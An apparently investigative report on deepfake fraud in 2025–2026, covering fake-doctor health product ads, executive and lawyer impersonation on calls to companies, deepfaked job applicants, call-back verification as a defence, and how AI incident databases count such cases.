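Beth Holland, an American, has lipedema, a chronic, incurable disease in which fat builds up abnormally in the legs and causes pain, swelling and reduced mobility. On Facebook she saw an advertisement for Svelta Venastra, a cream that would supposedly ease the symptoms and help drain retained fluid. The seller claimed to have tested it on more than 11,532 women, 96% of whom had noticed improvements. Oprah Winfrey, the singers Kelly Clarkson and Carnie Wilson, and Holland's own doctor, the Los Angeles lipedema surgeon David Amron, seemed to recommend it. Holland ordered six bottles for $300, but the cream did not help, according to *Woman Speaks Out After Being Scammed by Ad With Deepfake* (2025), an investigation by the American television programme TODAY.

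Amron described the video to the US Senate's Special Committee on Aging in July 2026. The fraudsters had combined real footage from his YouTube channel with an entirely AI-generated likeness and voice of his colleague Karen Herbst, who heads research at his institute. They added stolen media logos and AI-generated images of celebrities. TODAY reported that they had also manipulated the footage of Amron.

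Besides Holland, at least one other patient of Amron's bought the cream. Amron is one of the best-known lipedema surgeons in North America, so an advertisement aimed at women with the disease was likely to reach people he had treated. In this respect, a disease with few famous specialists is like a small market such as Guernsey, where a fake is worth trying only if it is cheap to make.

The Guardian's reference to fake doctors endorsing "skin creams" probably includes this case. Briefly's *Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds* repeats the reference. Holland thought she was buying a treatment for a painful disease that gets worse over time, though "skin creams" suggests a cosmetic.

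Amron's office first heard of the scam in the summer of 2025 and received many more reports in early September. His web developer reported every version of the advertisement to Meta and contacted the domain registrars and search engines that led people to the seller's websites. Each time one version came down, another appeared. After eleven days, Amron's staff sought help from television. Meta told TODAY that the version with Winfrey was no longer on Facebook and that the company used facial recognition to find fakes of celebrities. This method probably does little to help a surgeon known mainly to his patients. Amron testified that versions of the scam had since returned.

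A $300 order would not cover what the Sapphire Network paid marketers for each victim, let alone months of phone calls, but a health-product seller can complete the sale on a web page. The seller can buy roughly 234,000 views with $300 at about $1.28 per thousand, the rough average for the scam advertisements Meta considered higher risk. One order like Holland's in that many views would therefore cover the advertising, but not the cream, the postage or any refunds. Because each buyer brings in so little, the price of a video matters more to the seller than to a call centre, especially if the seller wants a different doctor for each disease and country.

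### Academics on TikTok and Instagram

On 11 August 2025 a colleague asked David Taylor-Robinson, a children's public health doctor at the University of Liverpool, whether he knew he was on TikTok. Someone had altered footage of him at a conference so that he appeared to talk about "thermometer leg", menopausal women's supposed habit of sticking a leg out of bed to cool down. He is not an expert on the menopause. At the end of the clip he appeared to recommend a probiotic from Wellness Nest, an American supplements company.

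*Revealed*, published in December 2025 by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, traced more of the videos, starting from the account that had posted this one. The charity's staff found that the account had also faked a video of Duncan Selbie, a former head of Public Health England, apparently using a talk from the same conference. They then searched several social networks for links to Wellness Nest's website and found more accounts with apparent deepfakes. They also asked some of the people shown whether the videos were genuine, and three American academics who appeared in other TikTok posts confirmed that theirs were fake.

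Full Fact counted eight videos of Selbie and described several of Taylor-Robinson, but gave no overall total. The figure of "hundreds" appears in NPHIC's *AI Deepfakes of Real Doctors Spreading Health Misinformation on Social Media* (2025), a short notice from an American association of public health communicators that refers readers to The Guardian. The figure may be right, but Full Fact's article has no count to support it.

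When the university reported the videos, TikTok replied that they broke no rules. Taylor-Robinson and his children then reported them, and TikTok decided that the videos did break its rules but only limited their reach. It banned the account after Full Fact wrote on 24 September, more than six weeks after the colleague's email. By then the thermometer-leg clip had over 365,000 views. TikTok blamed a moderation error.

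The other platforms did less. Google labelled the YouTube videos as altered or synthetic but left them up. Meta said it removed harmful misinformation, including promotions of miracle cures, but Full Fact could see no action against the accounts it had reported. X had not replied by the time the article appeared.

Wellness Nest said the accounts were "100% unaffiliated" with it. But the company pays people who bring customers to its website, and some of the links included the kind of code sellers use to work out whom to pay. Full Fact could not establish that these accounts belonged to the scheme. In an earlier statement, the company had admitted that some promotions went too far and said its small team could not monitor affiliates around the world. It did not tell Full Fact whether the accounts had produced any sales.

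Full Fact also found a blog that explained how to earn money from Wellness Nest by making deepfake videos. It linked to supposed guides on choosing whom to impersonate, writing scripts in different languages, copying voices and avoiding detection. These public instructions are unusually direct evidence of a repeated template, and could explain why unconnected people produce similar clips. It is unknown how many people followed them.

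Conference talks and podcasts suit these fraudsters because they provide long, clear footage of an expert speaking. In April 2025, EBU Spotlight's *‘Deepfake epidemic’* reported that a TikTok advertiser had used a 2023 podcast appearance by Karan Rajan, a British surgeon with 5.3 million TikTok followers, to sell moringa capsules. Rajan had been discussing endometriosis on the podcast. When he asked the advertiser to stop, the advertiser blocked him.

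### The other health cases in the February batch

Atherton's February paragraph on health cited four incidents, but only the lipedema cream case involved faking a real doctor to sell a treatment. In incident 1314, fraudsters used a doctor's likeness to sell an investment. Maurine Meleck, an 82-year-old from Ponte Vedra, Florida, saw a Facebook video of someone she recognised from the autism community. She had raised her 28-year-old grandson, who has autism and still lives with her, and wanted to save more for his future. The fraudsters got into her online bank account and took about $200,000, according to First Coast News' *'Just heartless'* (2025). The case resembles the fake finance ministers more than the cream, although it relied on the doctor's reputation in a community Meleck trusted, just as the cream fraud relied on Amron's.

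Incident 1317 was a health scam without a doctor. Fraudsters used a purported deepfake of Elon Musk to promote a "17-hour" treatment for diabetes.

The people in incident 1359 probably did not exist. Media Matters' *Scammers seem to be using deepfake and AI-generated influencers on TikTok* (2025) described a set of accounts with similar formats and products. In one account's videos, the same woman sold batana oil for hair growth while claiming at different times to be a doctor, a former Victoria's Secret model and the wife of Korea's highest-paid plastic surgeon. All of the accounts were gone from TikTok a few days after publication. The article named no victims or losses.

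Media Matters, an American media monitoring group, had followed such scams for years. In 2021 sellers of weight-loss supplements used stock photographs of doctors or a recycled clip of a doctor nodding and smiling. By 2023 some had switched to AI-generated doctors who nodded but did not speak. The sales method therefore predates the talking fakes, as it does in investment fraud.

Another case in the batch, which Atherton listed but did not discuss, is closer to Amron's. An elderly woman asked Vladimir Dobričanin, a Montenegrin surgeon and member of parliament, where she could buy eye drops she thought he had endorsed. He had not endorsed any, and he found a crude fake of himself online. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1338* (2026) links the advertisements to firms that had reportedly used fake endorsements to promote both health products and investments since 2021, and only later began making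 them with AI.

### Invented doctors at real hospitals

Fraudsters do not always impersonate a real doctor. On 9 January 2026, Guy's and St Thomas' NHS Foundation Trust in London warned in *Fraudulent weight loss videos on social media* (2026) of videos that appeared to show its clinicians using and recommending weight-loss patches. The people named and pictured did not work at the trust. Its deputy chief medical officer, Daghni Rajasingam, told Pye for *Hospital warns of AI-generated videos falsely showing doctors endorsing weight loss products* (2026) that, as far as the trust knew, the images were AI-generated.

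The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1405* calls these videos "doctor deepfakes", but the fraudsters had stolen a hospital's name, not a person's face. The evidence of AI use is stronger than in most cases. Full Fact's *Fake AI doctors endorse weight loss patches on social media* pointed to one sign that read "Accident Bresicinency" and another that turned into gibberish after three seconds. Google's Gemini also detected in one video an invisible watermark that Google's AI products add.

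The patches were still on sale months later. Healthcare Management's *Fraudulent weight loss advertisement warning* reported that King's College Hospital issued a similar warning a month after the first. In the summer, Ramsey's *Deepfake doctors used to peddle weight-loss patches* reported that Which? had found a YouTube advertisement with the Guy's and St Thomas' logo and another with the logo of the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. The advertiser had 200 live advertisements on Google and YouTube, several of them for patches. YouTube removed the ones Which? reported. Like Amron, the London trust said that a new version appeared as soon as one came down.

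Science Feedback's *Beware of AI-generated doctors giving health advice on social media* (February 2026) described 18 TikTok accounts with fake doctors, most of which did not openly promote products. Its staff had found them within a few hours. Some impersonated real American and Canadian doctors, and one account's two most popular videos had more than 14 million views. The fact-checkers suspected that the owners wanted to build large followings so they could earn money from TikTok's payments to creators or sell the accounts. Such an account may spread bad advice for months before anyone uses it for fraud, if anyone ever does.

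The supply continued into the autumn. Maldita.es' *From Doctors to Healers* (2026) identified 232 Facebook accounts that posted AI-generated health content in English and Spanish, some of them to sell supplements or guides. The accounts had more than 81.5 million followers in total, counting people once for each account they followed.

### The Balkans and Erik Brecelj

At least ten of the 22 scam IDs in Atherton's May roundup involve health products, compared with three of the 18 fakes he cited in February. The rise is weak evidence of what fraudsters were doing in 2026, because Atherton had been searching Balkan news and fact-checking sites for incidents the database had missed, and many of those he found dated from 2024.

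In the Balkan cases, sellers closely copied the settings of trusted sources. In Albania, they reportedly paired an emergency physician, Skënder Brataj, with a journalist, Blendi Fevziu, to promote a "miracle" cream. A Croatian video from September 2024 imitated a television news report in which somebody attacked the neurosurgeon Josip Paladino on air and he then recommended a pain treatment called Steplex. According to the AI Incident Database, the video led to a page that imitated the Croatian health ministry's and asked for orders and contact details.

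Erik Brecelj, a Slovenian cancer surgeon, has had his identity stolen repeatedly. The Medical Chamber of Slovenia warned about one fake advertisement in September 2023. On 6 June 2025 he discussed healthcare reform on a government podcast, and two weeks later a Facebook page called Great Wall Golf Club used a clip from it in a video selling a joint cream. *Fake Video Misuses Identity and Image of Actor Boris Cavazza* (Primožič, 2025) traced the rest of the video to an unrelated television programme, an old message to children from Cavazza, and footage of a fight in Georgia's parliament.

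This is one of the few health cases with a forensic analysis. The Deepfakes Analysis Unit, a group that examines suspicious media for fact-checkers, found that 83% of the audio departed from natural human speech. Mladen Borovič, a lecturer at the University of Maribor, found the fake Cavazza very convincing but noticed that Brecelj's lips did not match his words. The post had 22,000 views by the time Primožič's article appeared, and its link to the shop no longer worked.

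In October 2025 fraudsters used the same podcast interview to sell a second, unrelated product, Detoxil Water, a supposed cure for parasites. The Government of Slovenia's *Warning about new misleading advertisements* (2025) reported that someone in Vietnam managed the Facebook page and that the company behind the product claimed to be in the Seychelles.

The AI Incident Database added a Detoxil Water video as ID 1819 in November 2026. The entry includes a warning from the Medical Chamber that quotes the seller's claim that the product kills 98% of parasites in 72 hours. The chamber called the video a repeated misuse of Brecelj's identity. The chamber may have been responding to a new copy of the video, or the database's editors may have added an older warning, so the high ID number is weak evidence that the scam was still running that month.

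### What happened to patients

The recorded losses from health products are mostly small. Holland got her $300 back after telling her card company that the purchase was fraudulent, but AI Incident Database's *Incident 1341* lists her as having lost money and its description omits the refund. A Croatian woman reportedly bought an anti-parasite product after seeing a fake of the immunologist Stipan Jonjić (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1457*, 2026). Meleck's $200,000 loss is by far the largest in these cases, but it came from an investment scam.

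Delayed treatment would be a more serious harm, but the evidence for it is much thinner. Amron told senators that patients "may delay" proper care while their disease progresses. Sean Mackey, a Stanford professor whom fraudsters faked on TikTok, warned Full Fact of real harm when people abandon proven therapies. Neither described an actual case. Nothing suggests that Holland stopped seeing Amron because of the cream.

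The danger is greatest when the seller attacks a treatment that works. In 2024 an Australian advertisement for an unapproved product showed a fake of the endocrinologist Jonathan Shaw calling doctors "idiots" for still prescribing metformin, a standard diabetes drug. InSight+, published by the Medical Journal of Australia, reported that the video confused people with diabetes, but not that anyone gave up the drug. The fake Jonjić also recommended his product over conventional treatment, and the fake Brecelj called it crazy to use pills. Sellers have a reason to make these attacks, because patients who are satisfied with their prescription have little reason to buy a substitute.

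Only one source, OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Doctor Videos Spread Harmful Health Misinformation in Taiwan* (2025), reports that fake-doctor videos led some people to stop taking medication they needed. The summary is machine-written and gives no names, numbers or medical details. It is a reason to look for such cases in Taiwan, but not enough to establish that they happened.

Similar evidence comes from Brazil, where São Paulo police investigated YouTube videos that used the likeness of the doctor Hélio Brasileiro to give older viewers false advice. The OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Impersonate Doctor, Spread Harmful Medical Misinformation to Elderly* (2026), also machine-written, mentions health risks but describes no injured patient.

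There is also more concern about damage to trust in doctors than evidence of it. Axios' *Doctors' growing AI deepfakes problem* (2026), which reported the American Medical Association's call for stronger legal protection, said the fakes could further erode public trust. In September, Pelley's *Deepfake doctors peddling bogus cures are becoming more convincing* (2026) reported the same concern among Canadian physicians. Amron testified that the scams do erode patients' trust, but he offered no measurement. To measure the effect, a survey would have to separate the influence of fake videos from everything else that changes people's opinion of doctors.

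The individual cases mostly show patients trusting a familiar doctor too readily. Holland bought the cream because she thought Amron was behind it, and the woman in Montenegro asked Dobričanin where to buy the eye drops he seemed to have endorsed. People who have been deceived once may later doubt genuine medical advice. The burden on the doctors is easier to establish. They have to find the videos, report them repeatedly, and explain to patients that they have nothing to do with the product.

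### Why few buyers go to the police

Someone who loses $200,000 knows that a crime has taken place, and Meleck filed a police report. But someone who buys a useless cream may conclude only that it didn't work for them, and has no reason to suspect fraud unless they learn that the endorsement was fake. Those who do find out may be too embarrassed to report it, or may decide that a small sum isn't worth the trouble. A card refund also removes the main reason to report it.

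The police would have few leads in any case, because neither Amron's staff nor TODAY's reporters could find a legitimate company behind Svelta Venastra. Yoav Keren, whose company BrandShield sells drug makers protection against such scams, told TODAY that many of the products can be traced only as far as shell companies in East Asia.

British figures suggest that few cases reach the authorities. Report Fraud, the national reporting service, told Which? that it had received 48 reports about fraudulent weight-loss injections between March 2022 and June 2026, less than one a month. Losses totalled £10,993, or £229 per report. These reports concern injections, not patches, and include products that never arrived. They do not show how many buyers had seen a fake doctor. Britain's advertising regulator had issued 19 alerts about weight-loss advertisements in six months. The low number of reports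 could partly mean that few people buy, but it cannot be a full count of those who do. When a card company refunds an order like Holland's, the only record of the fraud may be in the company's files.

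## Executives and job applicants faked on calls to companies, 2025 to 2026

In March 2025, a finance director in Singapore sent fraudsters more than 1,600 times the amount of Holland's order. In executive impersonation, someone posing as a company's leader tells an employee to make a payment, and a single transfer can be worth millions of dollars. Other people fake their faces in job interviews and may be seeking a salary or access to the company's systems.

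### A finance director in Singapore

On 24 March 2025, someone posing as a multinational company's chief financial officer contacted its finance director on WhatsApp. The impostor told the director to join a video conference on 26 March about restructuring the regional business, and to speak to a partner at a law firm. A supposed lawyer then phoned, stressed that the project was important and confidential, and had the director sign a non-disclosure agreement. This order of events comes from the Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025; the sum is in Singapore dollars).

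The next day the fraudsters brought the meeting forward. On Zoom, the director met what looked like the chief executive and several others. On 26 March he transferred just over US$499,000 to another company's Singapore account, which the fraudsters controlled. They moved more than US$494,000 of it to Hong Kong.

When the fraudsters demanded another $1.4 million on 27 March, the director became suspicious and alerted his bank, HSBC, which told the police. By the next day, Hong Kong's police had withheld all the money that had reached accounts there, and Singapore's police had seized the remaining sum of about $5,000.

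The police attributed the faces on Zoom to deepfake technology, but did not say how they knew or whether the fake executives answered questions live. Singapore's authorities had warned businesses about this kind of fraud on 12 March, in a joint advisory published by the Singapore Police Force (2025). The fraudsters first contacted the director 12 days later.

### The $129 million indictment in New York

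On 5 November 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment charging Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit with wire fraud, identity theft and money laundering. No court has yet tested the allegations. Police had arrested Soall and Hazan in Spain and Sheetrit in Britain between June and September. The United States was still seeking their extradition, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026).

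Prosecutors say the scheme ran from July 2024 to February 2026, according to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026). They allege the group targeted thousands of companies, often starting in the accounting department. An employee would receive an email, apparently from the chief executive, asking for help with a confidential transaction. A phone or video call followed, according to the Associated Press report *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (ABC News, 2026). The fake chief executive told the employee to contact lawyers at a large international firm who were supposedly working on the same deal. The lawyers were also impostors, and one would tell the employee where to send the money.

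The group had accounts in nine countries and converted the proceeds into cryptocurrency. Soall allegedly played most of the British lawyers and kept a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026), a detailed summary of the prosecutors' press release, says the script included lines meant to stop employees from discussing the matter with colleagues. Hazan and Sheetrit allegedly laundered the money. Prosecutors quote Hazan as boasting that he had laundered more than $400 million in three years, about three times what this scheme allegedly took. If the boast is true, he also worked for other criminals.

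The largest loss prosecutors listed was $11.6 million, by a British financial technology company. A pet food company in Florida lost $5.2 million, a hospital system in Missouri $4.8 million, a mutual fund company in Massachusetts $4.6 million, a hospital system in California $3 million and a bank in Rhode Island $2.7 million. These six losses total $31.9 million, about a quarter of the alleged total. If the remaining victims lost as much on average, about 24 companies lost money in all.

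#### What prosecutors say AI did

According to the press release, the group used "super intelligence" to imitate the voices or images of executives and lawyers. That term normally means AI far more capable than any human, which the alleged scheme did not require. The release does not name a product.

The allegation is most specific about the chief executives, whose voices and sometimes faces the group allegedly copied on calls. Accounts differ on whether the group also used AI to imitate the lawyers. The reporter Jonathan Greig (2026) wrote in *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI* that the men used it to look and sound like them. In his newsletter, Palmer thought it unclear whether the men had made deepfakes of the lawyers or simply posed as them by phone.

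A fraudster has little need for a cloned voice at that stage, because an employee in Missouri who has never spoken to a particular London lawyer doesn't know how he sounds. Soall's handwritten script also suggests that he read his lines aloud himself, although he could have used live voice conversion as he did so. AI may therefore have mattered mainly in the first call, when the employee had to recognise the boss.

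### How this differs from an advertisement

Criminals trying to steal from a company have to research the employee and the boss, as at Arup, and the New York script also required a believable law firm. The maker of a fake Musk advertisement doesn't need to do any of this. But the six itemised losses averaged $5.3 million, almost 600 times what the Sapphire Network took from its average victim, so a gang can spend weeks on one company and still make a large profit.

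The New York group targeted thousands of companies, so it can't have spent weeks on each. The email presumably let the group find, with little effort, the few employees willing to help with a secret deal, and only those who replied needed a call. If about 24 companies paid and "thousands" means at least 2,000, at most about one target in 80 lost money.

This is also where cheap voice cloning would help such a group most, because the fraudsters need a new voice for almost every company that responds. By 2025, cloning a voice took only a short clip and a free account.

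Large thefts of this kind still don't require AI. An undated Fox News report on an Israeli case describes callers who posed as senior executives and told European companies to transfer money. It puts worldwide losses from the "Fake-CEO scam" at $1.8 billion in two years and does not mention AI. According to Fintech News Singapore, someone posing as the chairman of a company's headquarters called the chief executive of a Singapore firm on WhatsApp in April 2026 and told them to arrange funding for an acquisition. The firm sent US$36.3 million in five days, more than the Arup employee transferred. The report describes no cloned voice or fake video.

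If the allegations are true, the New York scheme is partly industrial by the four tests. The group repeated one script, divided the work between performers and launderers, and had victims in at least two countries, though perhaps only a few dozen. Low unit cost is the hardest test for it to pass. Emails and cloned voices are cheap, but each theft also needed people to play the boss and the lawyer convincingly, sometimes on video, and then to move millions of dollars through several countries.

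The theft from the Singapore finance director also involved a secret deal, a fake executive and a fake lawyer. It took place during the period covered by the indictment, and the New York group allegedly had accounts in Singapore and China. But neither country's authorities have linked the cases.

Other fraudsters have adapted the scam. In spring 2026, a private-sector victim joined a Zoom briefing that seemed to include foreign officials and ended with a deepfake of Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, thanking the victim for attending. A supposed lawyer then asked for money and promised that the government would repay it within 15 days, according to Mothership (2026). The victim sent S$4.9 million (about US$3.8 million). The victim had probably never met Wong, which suggests that the scam can work even when the fake leader is from outside the victim's company.

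### Fake faces in job interviews

In January 2026 Jason Rebholz, chief executive of the AI security company Evoke Security, advertised on LinkedIn for a security researcher (IT Brew, 2026). Within hours a stranger recommended a candidate whose profile picture looked more like a cartoon than a photograph, according to CybersecAsia's *Deepfake job applicant nearly fools AI‑security CEO in hiring interview* (2026). The stranger claimed to have worked with the candidate and sent a link to a résumé on Vercel, a platform for building apps.

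Rebholz suspected that an AI coding tool had produced the résumé, which would not have been unusual for a developer. The stranger's hurry to arrange an interview worried him more, according to CX Today's *Deepfakes Are Entering the Talent Pool, Putting Customer Trust at Risk*, but he went ahead with it. The Guardian reported that the candidate's face looked soft at the edges on the call, and that a contact at a deepfake-detection firm later examined the recording and concluded that the image was AI-generated. Experts have checked recordings in few of the other cases of live impersonation.

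Rebholz told the newspaper he could not tell whether the applicant wanted a salary or the company's secrets. *AI Security Startup CEO Shares Near-Miss With Deepfake Job Applicant* (2026), from Thailand's computer emergency response team (ThaiCERT), describes the scam as "believed to be linked to North Korean IT operatives".

The suspicion is reasonable because North Korean workers have often obtained remote jobs under false identities. In December 2024, American prosecutors charged 14 North Koreans over a scheme that allegedly took at least $88 million from businesses in six years to fund weapons. Some of the workers allegedly threatened to leak company information unless their employers paid them, according to Fortune (2025). *Your Next Data Breach May Start With a Job Interview*, by the lawyers Lee and Sanches (2026), reports that the FBI has documented more than 300 American companies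 that unknowingly hired North Koreans.

These figures count people hired under false identities, whether or not they used a deepfake. A worker with a stolen identity can show their own face to an interviewer who has never met the identity's real owner. A face swap is useful when the face must match a photograph, or when one person applies to the same company repeatedly. In 2024, for example, the security company KnowBe4 disclosed that a North Korean had used a stolen American identity to pose as an IT worker.

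Ordinary job seekers are probably behind some of the fake faces. Ben Walker of Glider, which sells interview software that scans for AI use, said in another Fortune article (2025) that deepfaked candidates were becoming more common partly because applicants hire professionals to take interviews for them. He considered more malicious cases rarer. The same article describes a recruiter who asked a candidate to wave a hand in front of their face, which can disrupt a face swap. The candidate left at once, and the recruiter never learned who it was.

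A fake applicant also has to do more work than someone who impersonates an executive, because the interview brings in no money by itself. Someone then has to do the job well enough to keep drawing a salary, or find something in the company's systems to steal or use for extortion.

### What security leaders told Pindrop

Companies seldom publicise attempts against them, so a survey could show how common this fraud is. In September 2026 Pindrop, which sells software for detecting fake voices, published a survey of more than 250 American security leaders. It found that 74% had encountered a "suspected" deepfake attack in the previous 12 months. One in four of those reported losses of more than $1 million (Palmer, 2026, *Deepfakes Are Becoming a Costly Reality for Businesses, Report Warns*).

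If the sample was exactly 250, about 185 people had suspected an attack, and about 46 of them, almost one organisation in five, reported losses above $1 million. Their combined losses would be at least $46 million in a year. The New York prosecutors allege that companies worldwide lost $129 million over about 20 months. Either much of the deepfake fraud against companies never becomes public, or the survey's figures are too high.

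There are several reasons to think the survey's figures are too high. A suspected deepfake may have been a human mimic or an awkward video connection. The losses include repairs and staff time as well as stolen money, so a company could report a large loss without having paid a fraudster. People who have dealt with an attack may be more willing to answer a survey about deepfakes. Pindrop also has a commercial interest in the results. Since 93% of respondents worried that their organisations were unprepared, the survey is good evidence that security leaders are concerned, but it is weak evidence of how often fraudsters succeed.

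### Calling back on a known number

An employee can stop almost any of these payments by ending the conversation and calling the executive on a number the company already has. This works however convincing the fake is, because the call reaches the real executive, who knows nothing about the deal. A fraudster who controls the WhatsApp account or Zoom meeting would also have to take over the executive's phone or change the number in the company's records.

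The number must come from somewhere other than the suspicious message, because replying to the same WhatsApp account or calling the number under an email reaches the fraudster. An employee who speaks to the fake lawyer may feel that a second, independent person has confirmed the deal, even though the fake chief executive supplied the lawyer's contact details. Calling the law firm's main switchboard would be a real check.

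Asking a personal question can also expose a fake caller. Someone called a Ferrari executive using a cloned voice of the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, including his southern Italian accent. The call ended when the executive asked something only Vigna would know, according to PYMNTS's *AI Fraud Now Fakes the Whole Meeting*. But the employee has to think of a good question while talking to someone who seems to be the boss, and the fraudster may have found the answer online.

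Visual checks are less reliable than calling the person back, because someone using a live face swap can respond to them. Atherton dates the reported real-time impersonation of Veriff's chief executive, Kaarel Kotkas, to May 2025 and describes it as an attempt, with no reported loss. A call to Kotkas's own number would have exposed a live fake as easily as a recorded one.

In the cases below, people often checked with the real person or organisation only after they had sent the money.

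| Case | What the victim sent | What exposed or stopped the fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Arup, January 2024 | $25.6 million | The employee checked with the company |
| New York investment firm, October 2024 | Nothing | The operations department stopped the payment |
| Singapore finance director, March 2025 | $499,000 | The fraudsters demanded another $1.4 million |
| Singapore chief executive, April 2026 | $36.3 million | The chief executive checked with the real chairman |
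| Fake Wong briefing, spring 2026 | S$4.9 million | The victim contacted the secretary to Singapore's cabinet |

News reports probably understate how well call-backs work. When an employee calls the real boss before paying, the company avoids the loss and the attempt is rarely reported.

Fraudsters try to prevent a verification call by making the deal secret and urgent. The Singapore director had signed a non-disclosure agreement, so calling a colleague might have seemed like a breach of contract. The fraudsters then moved the meeting forward by a day, leaving him less time to think. In the 2019 energy-firm theft, the caller had allowed only an hour. Palmer points out that employees may also find it hard to refuse a request from the head of the company, even one they think is odd. Calling back to check the boss's identity can feel like an accusation.

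A company can make the verification call less awkward by requiring it for every large or unusual payment. The employee then follows a routine instead of deciding whether to distrust someone. After the March 2025 theft, Singapore's police advised businesses to set rules for verifying video calls and to check urgent transfer requests through established channels.

Having a second department approve payments can help for the same reason. In October 2024 an employee of a New York investment firm received a message from a fake chief executive about a confidential deal, and was told to contact a lawyer. Edelson reported in *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (2026) that the employee authorised a transfer of $2.85 million, but the operations department stopped it at the last moment. The fraudsters had persuaded only the employee to keep the deal secret, and the payment still had to go through other staff.

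The rule also has to apply to senior staff, because they are the people fraudsters most want to reach. The victims in Singapore were a finance director and a chief executive, who may have had the authority to approve payments that a junior employee could not.

Call-backs are harder to use with job applicants, because the employer has no trusted number for a stranger. The employer can still call the main switchboard of the applicant's former company and ask for the referee by name. In Rebholz's case, the person who vouched for the candidate was also a stranger who had contacted Rebholz online.

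## How the database counts deepfake fraud, and what the counts show

The AI Incident Database depends mostly on news reports, so its counts reflect what journalists cover and what the editors find, as well as what fraudsters do. When an employee stops a fraud by phoning the real boss before paying, for example, journalists have little to report.

### From a news report to an incident ID

An entry begins when someone submits a report through the database's website or an editor searches for cases. Editors review every public submission, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. In one search, after reading about AI-made videos in Kosovo's 2026 election campaign, Atherton worked backwards through the local coverage to collect earlier incidents that the foreign press had mostly ignored.

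The editor then applies the database's definition of an incident, asking mainly whether the harm or near-harm depended on AI. A fake investment advertisement featuring a deepfake of a finance minister can pass this test even if no victim has come forward. The editors generally leave out political satire, such as a satirical deepfake of the same minister.

If the database already has an entry for the event, the editor adds the new report to it, so a theft that many newspapers cover counts as one incident. The last incident ID at the end of April 2026 was 1470, and the database held 6,173 reports by May, or about four per incident.

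Deciding what counts as a single event is harder. ID 715 covers more than 400 scams that reportedly cost Australians $8 million in 2023, according to the AI Incident Database. IDs 1477 and 1478 each cover one Florida household whose dog was missing. In both cases, scammers reportedly used AI-generated images of the dog to request a fraudulent vet payment. If the editors had split up the Australian scams in the same way, they would have created more than 400 entries. The whole database gained only 346 incidents in 2025, according to a Cybernews recount reported by the technology news site TechRound.

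The database has a category for near-duplicates, called "variants". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, a 2022 post on the database's blog by McGregor, Kevin Paeth and Khoa Lam, defines a variant as having the same causes as a known incident, doing similar harm and involving the same AI system. This works for a chatbot that gives many people the same bad answer, but it is difficult to apply to deepfake fraud because nobody knows whether two deepfakes of Elon Musk came from the same software. The editors often give similar scams separate IDs when the victims or countries differ, as they did with the five Musk cases Atherton cited in February.

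The editor also gives the incident a date, which is supposed to be when the event happened, not when the editor created the ID. A single date doesn't describe a long fraud well. The Swedish share-tip scheme ran throughout 2025, but its entry is dated 24 October, the date of the earliest news report. The entry for the lipedema cream is dated 3 December 2025, although Amron's office had heard of the scam that summer. Many other entries are dated the first of a month, probably because the editor knew only the month.

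### Why the tool's maker is usually unknown

Each entry also names the alleged developer of the AI system, the "deployer" who used it and the people it harmed. In fraud cases, the developer and deployer are often listed under placeholders, such as "Unknown voice cloning technology developers" and "Unknown scammers". Atherton told Booth that when a scam circulates on Facebook or Instagram, reports implicate Meta, but "what isn't simultaneously getting reported is what tools were used".

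Reporters usually have no way to find out which company's product made a deepfake. The victim sees only the finished clip, and the police may never identify the criminal who made it. ElevenLabs says its detection tool can identify audio made with its own technology. But a reporter would need a recording to test, and a negative result would leave every other company's product as a possibility.

As a result, nobody can use the database to tell which tools fraudsters prefer. The large platforms that carry the advertisements also appear in the records more often than the companies whose software made the fakes, regardless of which are more responsible.

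### How MIT's tracker sorts the incidents

The database holds everything from robotaxi crashes to fake doctors without a comprehensive structure, and Mylius told Booth that this made trends very difficult to see. His team's AI Incident Tracker adds one. Its language model reads the news reports under each ID and labels the incident in five ways:

- its cause, including whether a human or an AI system was responsible and whether the harm was intentional
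- one of seven broad domains of risk
- one of 24 narrower subdomains
- its risk level under the European Union's AI Act
- the severity of the harm, with a separate rating for each of ten types of harm

Deepfake fraud belongs in subdomain 4.3, "Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation", in the domain for malicious actors. The definition on the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, which explains the classification scheme, covers using AI to gain a personal advantage by cheating, fraud, blackmail or manipulating people's beliefs or behaviour. Its examples include impersonating someone for money, but also plagiarism in research or education and creating "humiliating or sexual imagery".

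Several incidents in the February batch would fit this definition without being deepfake fraud. They include alleged AI-assisted cheating at South Korean universities (ID 1270) and at least seven incidents involving sexual images of schoolchildren. Another subdomain covers toxic content, including pornography and child sexual abuse material, so a model that has to choose one subdomain could put a nude deepfake of a pupil in either.

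The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Classification Overview* puts 329 of the 426 incidents involving malicious actors (77%) in subdomain 4.3. Malicious actors accounted for 57% of all incidents from 2025. If 77% of those also belonged in 4.3, the subdomain held about 44% of the year's incidents (0.57 × 0.77). Even on a generous count, deepfake fraud makes up only about a quarter of the February batch, which consists mostly of events from 2025. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that a large part of 4.3 is not deepfake fraud.

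### Largest in 11 of 12 months

Mylius's statement in The Guardian, that fraud had been the largest group in 11 of the previous 12 months, refers to this broad category. The largest category can still account for far less than half of all incidents.

There were 346 incidents in 2025, or about 29 a month. If 44% of them were in subdomain 4.3, it had about 13 a month, and the other 16 were spread over 23 subdomains. With that share, 4.3 could easily lead in a given month, so Mylius's claim is believable, but it depends a good deal on how broad the category is. If the tracker had separate categories for financial fraud, sexual images and cheating, financial fraud might have led in fewer months.

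A monthly ranking also does not measure growth. A category can rank first every month while its number of incidents falls, as long as every other category has fewer.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the proportion of incidents in its tracker's category 4.3 (fraud, scams and targeted manipulation) rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of all reported incidents.

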